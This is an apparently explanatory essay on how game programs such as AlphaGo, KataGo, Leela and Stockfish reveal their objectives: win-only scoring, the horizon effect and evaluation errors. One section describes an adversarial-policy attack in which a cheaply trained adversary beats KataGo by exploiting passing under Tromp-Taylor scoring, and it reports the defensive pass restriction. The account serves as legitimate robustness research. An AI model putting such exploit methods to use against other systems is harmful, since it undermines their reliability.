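AlphaGo plays the safe move, while a program that maximized its margin would play the greedy one. If the programmers added just 0.002 to the terminal score for each point of margin, AlphaGo would switch to the greedy move.

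Professionals watching AlphaGo called such safe moves slack. One commentator used that word for its 80th move in the first game against Lee. Kierulf (2016), in *Four More Games*, wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing its opponent's last chances in that area. Irpan (2016) took the same view of an endgame move that gave up free points, arguing that AlphaGo would have kept the points if it had needed them.

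AlphaGo won its first game against Ke by half a point, the smallest possible margin. According to Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player*, DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo prioritized winning over winning by a lot. In New Atlas' *Google's AI beats world's top-ranking Go player*, AlphaGo's creators say they programmed it to avoid risk and maximize its odds of winning. The reward that Silver and colleagues published has no separate term for risk. AlphaGo looks cautious because a larger margin adds nothing to its reward, so extra points are not worth even a small chance of losing.

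AlphaGo sometimes wasted points for reasons other than caution. In AGA E-Journal's *Redmond’s AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017), the professional Michael Redmond compared games that AlphaGo had played against itself with earlier games by a version called Master, and complained of Master's "disturbing habit" of losing several points in the endgame and winning by the smallest margin. Late in a game, when both players can count the result, giving up a point may not make the win any safer. Every sensible move then wins with near certainty, so the terminal score ranks them equally, and tiny differences in the estimates or visit counts decide which one the program plays. A program that aimed at narrow wins would behave the same way in these endgames. But it would also give up points earlier, when it had a large lead and doing so was risky, whereas AlphaGo's score gives it no reason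 to take that risk.

AlphaGo's slow play when ahead also complicated attempts to measure its strength. DeepMind estimated how many free opening stones an older version would need to play evenly against a newer one. According to Okun's report from the match against Ke, DeepMind's David Silver cautioned that these figures might not convert directly into handicaps for humans. Professionals suggested that the slow play might be the reason. An AlphaGo that started with three extra stones might give its opponent ample chances to catch up.

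### Slack moves and real mistakes

A slack move and a blunder can look the same on the board. During AlphaGo's third game against Lee, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, proposed trusting the program, since he thought its apparent mistakes were probably better moves than they looked. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note that the loss partly invalidated his argument. He now thought that most of AlphaGo's apparently stupid moves were too clever for people to understand, but that a few were just stupid.

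Access to the program's estimates makes it easier to tell these cases apart. In the fifth game AlphaGo let a group of its own stones die, and onlookers feared a repeat of the fourth. In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's commentary on the game, Fan reports that he checked the data and found that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had hardly moved. The estimate was 56 per cent at move 26, the group died at move 59, and the estimate had passed 70 per cent by move 68. AlphaGo was therefore not giving up stones in a game it had already won. The steady estimate shows that its search assigned little value to the lost stones, but not that the search was right, and Fan concedes that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game there.

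The 99 per cent in the example would come from a trained network and a limited search, either of which may be wrong. Irpan therefore overstated the program's reliability when he argued that people build up a lead because they know their predictions are fuzzy, while a program can rely on its exact measure of uncertainty. In an online discussion, *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, one participant suggested choosing the larger margin whenever two moves had nearly the same chance of winning, so that the extra points would be a buffer against blind spots. A five-point threat that the network had overlooked would overturn a one-point lead but not a 30-point one. A program designed only to win might thus win more often if its score also rewarded points.

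AlphaGo's play when it was behind is harder to explain by the terminal score. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) describes how, in the fourth game, it began making threats that Lee could easily refute. The terminal score explains some of this, because a large loss scores the same as a small one. But some of the threats also reduced AlphaGo's own future opportunities, which a program that maximizes its chance of winning should preserve. The fault must therefore lie at least partly in its search or its estimates.

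### Games that are already won

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user described running version 0.24.1 against Stockfish. Leela outplayed Stockfish in the middle of the game, then gave away pieces for nothing in endgames it was winning. It played properly only when the fifty-move rule was about to make the game a draw.

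The fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Until that limit comes near, a win in ten moves and a win in ninety have the same terminal score. If Leela has a rook to spare, giving it away doesn't lower the score either. As the limit approaches, the search starts to find draws at the end of lines that make no progress. The values of those lines fall, so moves that make progress score higher by comparison.

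This timing indicates that Leela drifted because its scores were tied, not because it evaluated the position wrongly. A program that couldn't win the endgame would have kept drifting past the limit, but the user reports that Leela won as soon as delay could change the result. The account comes from one user's games on one computer, but the explanation would apply to any program that scores all wins alike.

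Programmers of older chess engines had faced the same problem. An engine that finds a forced checkmate in three moves can put it off, find another forced checkmate in three, and put that off too. The usual remedy is to subtract a little from a checkmate's score for every ply needed to reach it, so the engine chooses the quickest one.

That remedy works only when the search reaches the checkmate. Leela's developers instead added a network output that predicts how many plies remain in the game (Haque, 2021). Leela's search can use this prediction to give a small bonus to moves that shorten a game it is winning or prolong one it is losing. The bonus is capped, so it mainly affects the choice between moves with nearly equal values. If two moves each have a value of 0.98 and the network predicts 20 more plies after one and 90 after the other, the bonus favors the quicker win.

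Under the rules of chess, a quick win is worth no more than a slow one. Leela's original score matched the rules exactly, but the people watching it wanted quick wins.

### Adding points to the win

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, changes the terminal score itself. Wu posts as lightvector, and in a forum thread, lightvector, in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, explains that KataGo maximizes a utility with a win-loss part and a score part. If KataGo finishes a game x points ahead, with x negative for a loss, the basic form of the utility is:

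U(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is 1 for a win and -1 for a loss, as in AlphaGo. In the second, b is the width of the board, normally 19, and c sets how much points matter. KataGo sets x₀ near its current estimate of the final score, so the curve is steepest around achievable scores. The arctangent flattens out, which keeps the second term between -c and c. Without such a limit, a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a good chance of an ordinary one. On a 19-wide board, the first 19 points above x₀ are worth as much as all further points combined.

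With x₀ at 15 and c at 0.3, the safe move in the earlier example has an expected utility of about 0.86 and the greedy move about 1.06, so KataGo plays the greedy one. It would do so for any c above roughly 0.05. With c at 0.3, it would still choose the greedy move if that move's chance of winning were only 89 per cent. KataGo therefore accepts a higher risk of losing, as estimated by its network, in return for points. Whether it actually loses more games depends on how reliable that estimate is, as the argument about blind spots suggests.

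The score term rewards KataGo for contesting the last few points of a won endgame. It also helps when KataGo is far behind. In that position, a program that counts only wins gives all its moves similarly low chances of winning, and it may play erratically, as AlphaGo did. KataGo still rates a move that loses by 10 points above one that loses by 40. This makes it more useful for handicap games and for people who want to know how many points they lost through mistakes.

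The thread also shows how easily a user could misread the objective. People had objected that the program reported a figure called scoreMean as if it were points. Wu decided to keep both the old estimate and a newer one inside the program and to continue calculating utility from the old one, so the figure on a user's screen may differ from the one that guides the search.

### The worth of a draw

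Many chess programs have had a setting called contempt, typically used against weaker opponents, that lowers the value of a draw below the usual 0. Suppose an engine can choose between a solid move that wins 5 per cent of the time and otherwise draws, and a sharp move that wins 30 per cent of the time, draws 44 per cent and loses 26 per cent.

| Score for a draw | Value of the solid move | Value of the sharp move |
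|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| -0.2 | -0.14 | -0.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

At the normal setting, the engine scores the solid move slightly higher. With contempt turned on, it plays the sharp move, although its estimates of the position have not changed, and loses about a quarter of its games. The setting in the last row would suit a player who leads a match by a point and needs only a draw in the final game. The value of a draw to the people running the engine depends on things outside the game, so no single number can be right in every match.

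An engine whose network produces only one value for each position cannot properly adjust the value of a draw, because 0.05 might mean that a draw is almost certain or that either side could easily win. Haque describes another addition to Leela that solves this problem, an output that gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. A programmer can then assign any value to a draw after training.

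For some years, Stockfish's developers used a different method. They left the draw at 0 and added a small bonus for the engine's own side to its evaluation of unfinished positions. In a minimax search, the two methods lead to the same moves. An engine that values a draw at -0.2 pawns prefers any position it rates above -0.2. Adding 0.2 to the engine's rating of every unfinished position puts those same positions above a draw valued at 0, and checkmate scores are too large for the bonus to matter.

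Taken literally, the first engine has a preference against draws and the second overestimates its chances. Their games could not reveal this difference, just as they could not show whether the material bonus was a reward or an estimate. Someone with access to the evaluations could compare them with results and find that the second engine is too optimistic. But its programmers added the optimism to make it avoid draws, so calling it a mistaken belief would miss its purpose.

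### A pass that loses the game

The programs discussed so far usually won despite their odd play, but KataGo lost to an adversary that exploited the way Go ends. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained the adversary only to beat KataGo, and it played so badly otherwise that human amateurs could defeat it. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo's strongest network at the time, playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

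A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not avoid capture, and remove them before counting. Computer programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which need no agreement because they treat every stone on the board as alive. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones.

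The adversary, playing Black, secures one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo is dominant. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Suppose Black holds a corner of 40 points and has 14 stones scattered elsewhere, while White has 35 stones, plus 7.5 points for moving second. The remaining 272 points are empty and touch both colours.

| Method of counting | Black (adversary) | White (KataGo) |
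|---|---|---|
| Players remove dead stones | 40 | 328.5 |
| Tromp-Taylor | 54 | 42.5 |

White could easily have captured the scattered stones and won under either method, but it lost because it passed.

Some Go players dismissed the result as a scoring technicality because KataGo had won by human convention. An explanatory essay, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, called the exploit uninteresting because it works only against versions with little or no search. Wang and colleagues reply to the scoring objection that KataGo was both trained and configured to use the Tromp-Taylor rules, so the adversary had not changed the rules. Wu independently confirmed the weakness.

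The reply is sound if the intended result is a win under those rules. KataGo's terminal score then correctly counts the final position as a loss, and the fault is closer to a wrong belief. The version without search plays moves straight from its policy network, which proposed a pass where passing loses. It never looks ahead to a finished game, where the terminal score would show the loss. More search helps, whereas it would make KataGo more willing to pass if the score were at fault. A very small amount of search is not enough, however. Against a KataGo that made 8 visits per move, the adversary still won 88 per cent of the time when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, and 15 per cent when it assumed that KataGo did no search. The search has to try KataGo's pass and then the opponent's to find the danger, and 8 visits may be too few to do that.

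The objectors have a point if KataGo's users meant it to win at Go as people play it. The Tromp-Taylor score would then describe a slightly different game, and an engine that pursued it perfectly would have the wrong aim, since it would spend moves capturing stones that both players knew were dead. The pass that lost the game would have been reasonable, and the error would lie in the scoring. If users meant KataGo to play the game that Tromp-Taylor scoring describes, the same moves reflect a wrong belief instead.

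Wang and colleagues also barred KataGo from passing until every legal move it had left was inside territory that was already permanently its own. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly: the restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits per move. A later adversary beat the restricted version by other means. The rule's success doesn't show which part was faulty, because a ban on passing would work just as well if the terminal score had been wrong.

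### Changing the score and watching the play

To test whether the terminal score causes a habit, an experimenter can change that score, keep the rest of the program fixed and see whether the play changes to match. The test needs positions where the old and new scores rank the moves differently. For KataGo, the experimenter could set c to 0 and look at won endgames. If the program starts wasting points, the score term had been preventing it. If it wastes just as many points at either setting, it more likely misjudges endgames. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) provides endgame puzzles with exact scores and optimal moves, which would let the experimenter count the wasted points precisely. Comparing KataGo with AlphaGo would give much weaker evidence, because the two programs differ in many other ways.

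Learned networks make the test harder. AlphaGo's value network learned to predict wins and losses, so rewriting the code that scores finished games would affect only the play-outs and the search lines that reach the end of the game. The network would still give estimates based on the old score. Retraining it would fix that but would also change the rest of the program. KataGo and Leela largely avoid the problem because their networks predict several features of the result separately, such as the winner, the margin or the chance of a draw. The program then combines these predictions, and an experimenter can change how it does so without changing the network.

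The test would show no effect on the version of KataGo that lost by passing. An experimenter could replace the Tromp-Taylor count with one that removes dead stones, or reverse the scores for winning and losing, and that version would still pass at the same moment. The terminal score shaped its network during training, but without search the program does not use that score to choose a move.

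## The depth limit and the horizon effect

Minimax with a depth limit behaves as if the game stopped at the search horizon, as *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) notes. This often does little harm, because a player with more pieces tends to win. But a program that compares positions only at the horizon can raise its score by delaying a loss until just past the horizon.

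Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this the horizon effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973), he traced it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending the search. His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), gives a fuller account. For a program that stops early, he wrote there, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist". In his simplest example, the program plays White, is a rook behind, and searches one ply without checking for further captures. It takes a defended rook with its queen because the material is then level, but its search doesn't reach Black's next move, which captures the queen.

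### The trapped bishop

In Berliner's classic example, a program searches three plies and then runs a quiescence search of captures. Friedel (2020) retells the example in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*. A black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then advances another pawn to c4 and takes the bishop a move later. A human player sees at once that White will lose the bishop.

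The program first searches the retreat, bishop to b3. After Black plays a pawn to c4 and White makes any move, the quiescence search finds that a pawn takes the bishop. The program then tries advancing a pawn to e5, which attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and the trade is even. Black does better to take the pawn, and White then retreats the bishop to b3 on the third ply. The quiescence search finds no capture that wins the bishop, because Black must first play the pawn to c4, which is not a capture.

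| Line searched | Captures found afterwards | Estimated cost to White | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop to b3, pawn to c4, any move | Pawn takes bishop | The bishop | Black wins the bishop |
| Pawn to e5, pawn takes pawn, bishop to b3 | None that win the bishop | A pawn | Black plays pawn to c4 and wins the bishop |
| A move later: rook takes bishop, knight takes rook, bishop to b3 | None that win the bishop | A rook for a bishop | Black plays pawn to c4 and wins the bishop |

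So the program gives up the pawn. When it searches again from the new position, it finds the bishop in as much danger as before, so it gives up a rook for Black's bishop to delay the loss again. By the weights in Shannon's formula, the program loses 3 points in the two sacrifices, as much as the trapped bishop is worth, and Black still wins the bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

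The search shows that the program's objective was to keep its material, though the moves alone might suggest that it was to give pieces away, more strongly with each sacrifice. At each turn the program chose the line that seemed to lose the least material by the time the search stopped. It gave pieces away because it wrongly evaluated a bishop still on the board at the horizon as safe.

### Gains taken too early

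Berliner called this the negative horizon effect. He also described a positive horizon effect, which other writers had largely overlooked. In this case, a program takes an advantage too early because a larger one lies beyond the horizon.

In one of his positions, White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn two squares from promotion. A three-ply search finds that White can push the pawn at once and win a knight, which Black must give up to stop the pawn from becoming a queen. But White must then force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. White should instead leave the pawn where it is and bring the bishop to d4 in two moves. Black cannot prevent this, and the pawn then becomes a queen before Black can trade the knight for it. The queen appears on the seventh ply at the earliest, beyond the reach of the search, so the program pushes the pawn at once and wins only the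 knight.

Even a five-ply search would have been too shallow, so Berliner did not blame the search for this. He thought a program needed to recognise that the pawn could promote, treat this as a secure advantage, and compare several ways of using it before choosing one.

A program may also play for a gain that it can't keep. In another position, White would like a knight on e5, but Black can drive it away at once with a pawn. A five-ply search finds that White can trade pawns and then rooks first, so that the knight arrives on the fifth ply and the pawn move that drives it away comes on the sixth. The program makes the first trade, and its search reaches that pawn move only afterwards. Searching further captures at the horizon would not have helped, because the pawn move is again a quiet one.

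### Ways to search further

Quiescence search is the oldest remedy, and its limits depend on which moves it includes. According to *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess engine that learned by playing itself, all engine authors include captures that win material, but they disagree about other captures, checks and pawns close to promotion. Including too many moves takes time from the main search, while including too few lets some of the horizon effect return. Lecture notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) add that captures must end when there are no pieces left to take, but checks can go on forever.

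So programmers also extended the main search. Greenblatt's chess program of 1967 searched two plies further whenever it found a new best line. In the bishop example, that is enough to reveal Black's pawn move to c4, and the program keeps its pawn. But Berliner pointed out that two extra plies expose only threats that take one move to carry out. He thought few people had noticed this limit because the programs of the time played too weakly for longer threats to matter much.

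Another remedy is to search deeper after particular moves. Hyatt (2006), in *What is horizon effect?*, names checks and captures as the most common delaying moves. A player whose queen is trapped can keep giving check, and the opponent has to answer each check before taking the queen. If each check and its reply use up two plies, a few checks push the loss past the horizon. Many engines therefore search a ply deeper after a check.

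Singular extensions apply this idea without any special knowledge of chess. A move, such as the only good reply to a threat, is singular if the search finds it much better than every alternative. The program searches more deeply after a singular move. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) introduced the technique in ChipTest, an ancestor of Deep Blue that won the 1987 North American computer chess championship. They argued that the extensions contributed more to the program's success than the machine's speed, which others had credited.

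Deep Blue used a more elaborate version. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) explain in *Deep Blue* that the search should ideally go two plies deeper for every pair of a forcing move and its forced reply. This would restore exactly the depth that a delaying move uses up, but the search would grow out of control. Deep Blue instead gave each side a fraction of a ply in credit for such moves, and extended the search only after one side had built up more than two plies of credit. In a typical three-minute search, it examined all lines to about 12 plies and could follow some forcing lines to about 40. The team estimated that this selectivity reduced the search depth everywhere else by two plies.

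Even so, Campbell and colleagues acknowledged that Deep Blue could suffer from horizon effects. Its software searched the first part of each line and special chips searched the rest, under different rules. When a search is split this way, a program can get a better score by shifting a problem from the part that would detect it to the part that would not. The trapped bishop problem was shifted in the same way, from the main search to the quiescence search.

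Berliner wanted to remove that boundary by using the same rules throughout. He thought a program should stop searching only when every feature in its evaluation had settled, from material to the position of a knight. He built CAPS-II on this principle. It solved many tactical problems, often searching ten plies deep when the best programs reached five, but it played poor chess overall. Berliner also conceded that any real program would need some limit on depth or time.

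A deeper search makes the horizon effect rarer but does not eliminate it. One delaying move and its reply postpone a loss by two plies, so a program that searches two plies deeper needs another delay in the same line to hide the loss. It will reject the line if the delays together give up more than the loss itself. Large sacrifices therefore soon stop looking worthwhile, but a series of checks that give up nothing can keep the loss hidden from a much deeper search.

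Berliner concluded from this defect that programs whose work grew exponentially with depth would never play at master level, since each further two plies took about 20 times as long. Faster machines and selective extensions proved him wrong. Deep Thought, another ancestor of Deep Blue, beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. But in a 1992 encyclopedia article quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called delaying moves an "unresolved defect" of chess programs.

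### The effect in current engines

Engines now seldom give pieces away like this. In 1983, Friedel tried commercial chess computers on a position that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many of them tried to save the rook by putting four pawns, one after another, in the way of the bishop attacking it. White took all four, and the game became a draw. When Friedel republished the article in 2020, he gave the position to an engine that runs in a web browser, and it won easily with a thousandth of a second per move.

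Extensions are part of the reason. Stockfish has used a restricted form of singular extensions since 2009, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Singular Extensions*. In the forum discussion *The Great Stockfish NPS Debate*, DrCliche (2021) doubted that a modern engine would miss any tactics except the deepest, but could imagine Stockfish noticing an important positional feature much too late.

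A test from March 2026 shows that some of the horizon effect remains. In *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement*, Martan (2026) gave two engines a composed position that White can draw. Leela ranked the right first move highest at once but did not rate the position as a draw until its main line reached White's tenth move. A development version of Stockfish had to reach White's eighth move to do so. It then kept the correct score when Martan returned to the starting position, because the result was still in its memory.

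Neither engine sacrificed anything to push the result beyond its search horizon. In *Horizon effect*, another online discussion, Bicknell, Nordlandia and Muller considered a similar position. Muller objected to calling it a horizon effect in the classical sense, because the result was so far away that the engine did not need desperate moves to hide it. By this definition, the effect requires a loss close enough to the horizon for a delay to hide it. A wider definition would include anything the search misses because it stops too early.

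### The depth test

An experimenter can test for the horizon effect by running the engine on the same position at increasing depths and leaving everything else unchanged. If the odd move disappears or turns up later in the line, the horizon caused it. The engine with the mixed-up terminal scores would fail in the same way at any depth.

In the bishop example, a five-ply search that begins with the pawn sacrifice reaches Black's pawn move to c4, and its quiescence search then finds the capture of the bishop. To hide the loss again, the program would have to include both the pawn sacrifice and the rook sacrifice in one line. Together they lose as much material as the capture of the bishop, so that line would not improve the program's score.

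Muller posted a log that shows the same thing in practice. The engine is losing a chess-like game played on a much larger board.

| Depth in plies | Move finally preferred | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The original plan | -8.97 |
| 6 | A sacrifice, then the original plan | -12.40 |
| 7 | A sacrifice, then the original plan | -14.04 |
| 8 | The same sacrifice, then a different move | -17.14 |
| 9 | The different move, without the sacrifice | -19.67 |
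| 10 | The same | -19.67 |
| 11 | The same | -19.62 |

The engine's plan scored -10.56 in a four-ply search. At six plies, the engine found a strong reply to the plan, and the score fell to -18.37. It then found a sacrifice that the opponent had to capture immediately. The sacrifice and capture used up two plies, so the search no longer reached the strong reply. The new line scored -12.40, close to the four-ply score minus the value of the sacrificed material. At nine plies, the search found the same reply after the sacrifice, and the line's score fell to -23.38. The engine abandoned the sacrifice after about 70 minutes.

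The test can also mislead. In this log, the sacrifice survived two increases in depth, so an experimenter who stopped at eight plies might have concluded that the engine really preferred it. When a habit disappears at greater depth, that is good evidence of a horizon effect, but a habit may persist only because the search needed to remove it is too deep to run. It may also persist because the evaluation function misjudges the position at every practical depth, as happens with some fortresses, where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely.

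Another reason scores at neighbouring depths are hard to compare is that they swing up and down according to which side moves last before the horizon. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, explains that this happens because having the next move is usually an advantage. Comparing depths two plies apart avoids most of the swing. The depth an engine reports is also an unreliable measure of how far it has searched. Stockfish's *General terms* defines it as a count of search rounds with "no simple connection" to the actual depth, and the deepest lines usually go well beyond it.

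### A cut-off or a short-term preference

A more basic problem is that the depth test can't distinguish a planner that values only the near future from one that has a longer-term objective but has to stop searching early. Suppose a program's whole objective is to have as much material as possible three plies from now. Changing the three to a five will change its moves, just as it would for an engine whose objective is to win but which searches only three plies ahead. The test can't separate the two because the number it changes is part of the first program's objective and only a search limit in the second.

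*Giraffe* prints two versions of minimax. The first searches to the end of the game. The second adds a depth parameter, which falls by one with each ply. When it reaches zero, the program returns the evaluation function's estimate. The lines that score finished games are identical in both versions, so a checkmate on the thirtieth ply scores the same as one on the third, if the search reaches it. The limit exists only so that the search finishes in a reasonable time.

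A program with a preference for the short term would instead value a result less the later it came, or ignore results after a certain ply. Some engines do score slower checkmates slightly lower, which is a real preference of this kind, but the deduction is too small to make them accept a loss. Code can also favour early moves for reasons unrelated to preference. Deep Blue abandoned a line if an earlier choice of move could have led to the same position, on the assumption that a good move is best played early. Its programmers included this rule to reduce the search.

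The trapped bishop also provides some evidence. Three plies after the immediate retreat, the bishop is still on the board, and Friedel notes that if it takes the pawn on c4, a simple count at that point has White a pawn ahead. A program that chose moves only by the material count after three plies would therefore have retreated at once. The actual program sacrificed the pawn because its quiescence search continued past the third ply and found the capture of the bishop.

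It is simpler to suppose that the programmers wanted an estimate of how the game would go, and searched further wherever a position was too unsettled to give a good one. If the program instead valued its material after three plies and any captures that follow, then by the same reasoning Deep Blue's objective would extend 12 plies in some lines and 40 in others, depending on how many forced replies they contained. Evaluation functions also support the simpler reading, since they often give a bonus for an advanced pawn, which is valuable mainly because it may become a queen later.

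Ordinary impatience would not explain the sacrifice either. Suppose a program sees the whole line but multiplies every gain or loss by a discount factor γ for each ply of delay. If it retreats at once, it loses the bishop on the fourth ply. If it advances the pawn first, it loses the pawn on the second and the bishop on the sixth. With a pawn worth 1 and a bishop worth 3, the values are:

Retreat: −3γ⁴

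Sacrifice first: −γ² − 3γ⁶

The sacrifice is better only if 3γ²(1 − γ²) is greater than 1. That expression reaches a maximum of 0.75 when γ² is one half, so no discount factor would lead the program to give up the pawn. It could give up a pawn to delay the loss of a rook, since a two-ply delay can justify the sacrifice when the threatened piece is worth more than four pawns. A program with a fixed cut-off gives up a pawn to delay the loss of a bishop because it scores the loss as avoided rather than delayed.

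A programmer could also leave the depth at three and improve the evaluation function so that it recognised a trapped bishop. The engine would then stop giving up the pawn. This edit seems to correct a belief, but it would change the objective of a program whose objective was the evaluation itself. The code that scores finished games favours describing the edit as a corrected belief, because those scores can override the evaluation's estimate. Without that code, the program would only maximize an estimate at a fixed depth. Both descriptions would then fit the program equally well, and a reader would have to find out why the programmer had chosen that depth.

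## The evaluation function and positions it misjudges

Shannon's formula shows how a hand-written evaluation function works. It can be applied, for example, to an endgame in which White is a pawn down but has sound pawns and active pieces, and material is otherwise equal.

| Feature | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | 5 | 6 | 1 | -1.0 |
| Weak pawns | 0 | 2 | -0.5 | +1.0 |
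| Legal moves | 31 | 22 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| Total | | | | +0.9 |

An engine playing White prefers this position to a level one, which would score 0. One could say that the engine wants mobility and will give up a pawn for ten extra legal moves, or that it expects ten extra moves to help it win about as much as an extra pawn would. The sum is the same under both descriptions, so a reader choosing between them has to look at where the weights came from and what happens to the score once the search finds the real result.

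### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

Deep Blue's evaluation was also a sum, but of about 8,000 features, up from about 6,400 in the 1996 machine. For one group of features, which Campbell and colleagues describe in detail, the chip looked up a value for the rooks in each column of the board. The value depended on whether an enemy pawn stood in the column, what else blocked it, whether Deep Blue had a pawn of its own there, how many rooks it had, and how central the column was. If the column was next to the enemy king, part of the value also went into a separate score for king safety, which the program scaled down as pieces left the board.

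This scaling led Deep Blue to favor trading pieces whenever its own king was less safe than its opponent's. This tendency came from the way the program adjusted another score, though an observer might have thought the program valued trades in themselves.

The team set most of the weights by hand. An automatic tuning method showed that the hand-set weights for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low, and the team raised them before the 1997 match. Deep Thought's builders had already used a tuning program based on least-squares fitting, as its programmer recalled 12 years later in *DT eval tune*.

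Some of Deep Blue's features make little sense as goals. One penalised the player who was ahead if all their remaining pawns were on one side of the board. Another reduced the score when each player had a single bishop and the two moved on squares of opposite colours. Such endgames are often drawn even when one player has extra material. The hardware of an earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, couldn't recognise bishops on opposite colours, but the team thought the feature important enough to add in software, although this slowed the machine and caused errors in the search. A program needs the bishop correction to estimate its chances of winning, but not to maximise material.

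Deep Blue also gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to opening moves that grandmasters had played. The size of the bonus depended on how often they had played the move, how strong the players were and how well it had turned out. The team treated all of these as evidence that the move was good, though the bonus could look as if it was meant to make the program imitate grandmasters.

### What a Stockfish score means

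Stockfish's developers have replaced the hand-written sum with a neural network. They introduced the first networks in 2020 and trained them to predict the score that a moderately deep search with the old evaluation would return. They removed the old evaluation in Stockfish 16.1, according to the release notes. For the current version, Stockfish 19, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network.

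Leela's network learned from the results of games, so Stockfish's network learns about results at second hand. Its training program first converts Leela's score into an expected result. It can then mix in how the game really ended:

target = λ · (result expected from the score) + (1 − λ) · (actual result)

Training adjusts the network to bring its own expected result closer to this target. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 the target depends only on the actual result.

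Stockfish still displays its scores in pawns, but the unit no longer refers to material. According to the Stockfish FAQ, a score of 1.00 now means that the engine would win half the time against an equally strong opponent, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. Pawns are an awkward measure of winning chances. *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), by Leela's developers, explains that going from one pawn to two usually decides the game, while going from 10 to 11 makes no difference.

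The developers derive this scale from games that Stockfish plays against itself. They last refitted it on 1 September 2026, using 109 million positions from about 2 million games. With a typical amount of material on the board, the fitted curve for a score v is close to:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − v) / 0.2))

The chance of losing follows from the same formula with −v in place of v, and the rest is the chance of a draw.

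| Displayed score | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.50 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| 1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.50 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| 2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The refit changed a score of 0.78 to 1.00 but had no effect on play, because it altered only the displayed numbers, according to the developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). The display is therefore weak evidence that the number inside the program is a belief. One could fit a similar curve to Shannon's sum, or to anything else that tends to rise with the chance of winning. The training target is better evidence, since it shapes the number that the search compares.

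Game results can also be a misleading check on the evaluation. In the 2020 forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, Alayan explained that the project's test system recorded a game as a win once the score had stayed above 4.00 for a few plies, although some of those games would have ended in a draw. If Stockfish wrongly kept scoring a drawn position above 4.00, the game was recorded as a win, which seemed to confirm the score.

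### Fortresses and blocked positions

Such errors are most likely in fortresses, because the stronger side can be far ahead and still have no way to break through. An extreme example is the position named after the mathematician Roger Penrose. White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, and is 29 points behind by Shannon's weights. But pawns hem in Black's queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by moving the king around the light squares until the fifty-move rule ends the game, but loses if the first move is not a king move.

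Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, collected 53 puzzles of this kind and gave them to a version of AlphaZero trained on a reduced budget. In the original Penrose position, the value network predicted that White would win. After a million steps of search, the program predicted that White would lose. Overvaluing material can't explain the network's error, because a material count would not favour White. In another puzzle, White had only two legal moves, both leading to a draw. The network again predicted a win for White, but this time the search corrected it.

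AlphaZero rarely meets such positions when it plays itself from the normal starting position. Zahavy and colleagues therefore started some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions.

| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Normal self-play | 3.64% |
| Self-play that also starts from the puzzles | 96.23% |
| The same with some puzzles held back, tested on those | 88.24% |
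| Self-play from one Penrose position, tested on another | 11.76% |

The terminal scores stayed at 1, 0 and -1 throughout. If they had caused the mistake, more practice under the same scores would have reinforced it. Practice removed it instead, so the error was in the network's learned predictions. The last row shows that improvement on one blocked position did not transfer well to a different one. With further changes, including starting games with different values of the fifty-move counter, AlphaZero solved the whole set.

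Human players have used blocked positions against engines in real games. In *More on computers and humans*, Mackenzie (2008) relayed a reader's account of the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura playing very fast online games against a computer. Nakamura deliberately gave up material to block the position, then drew under the fifty-move rule while a piece or two behind. The reader suspected a flaw in the computer's evaluation.

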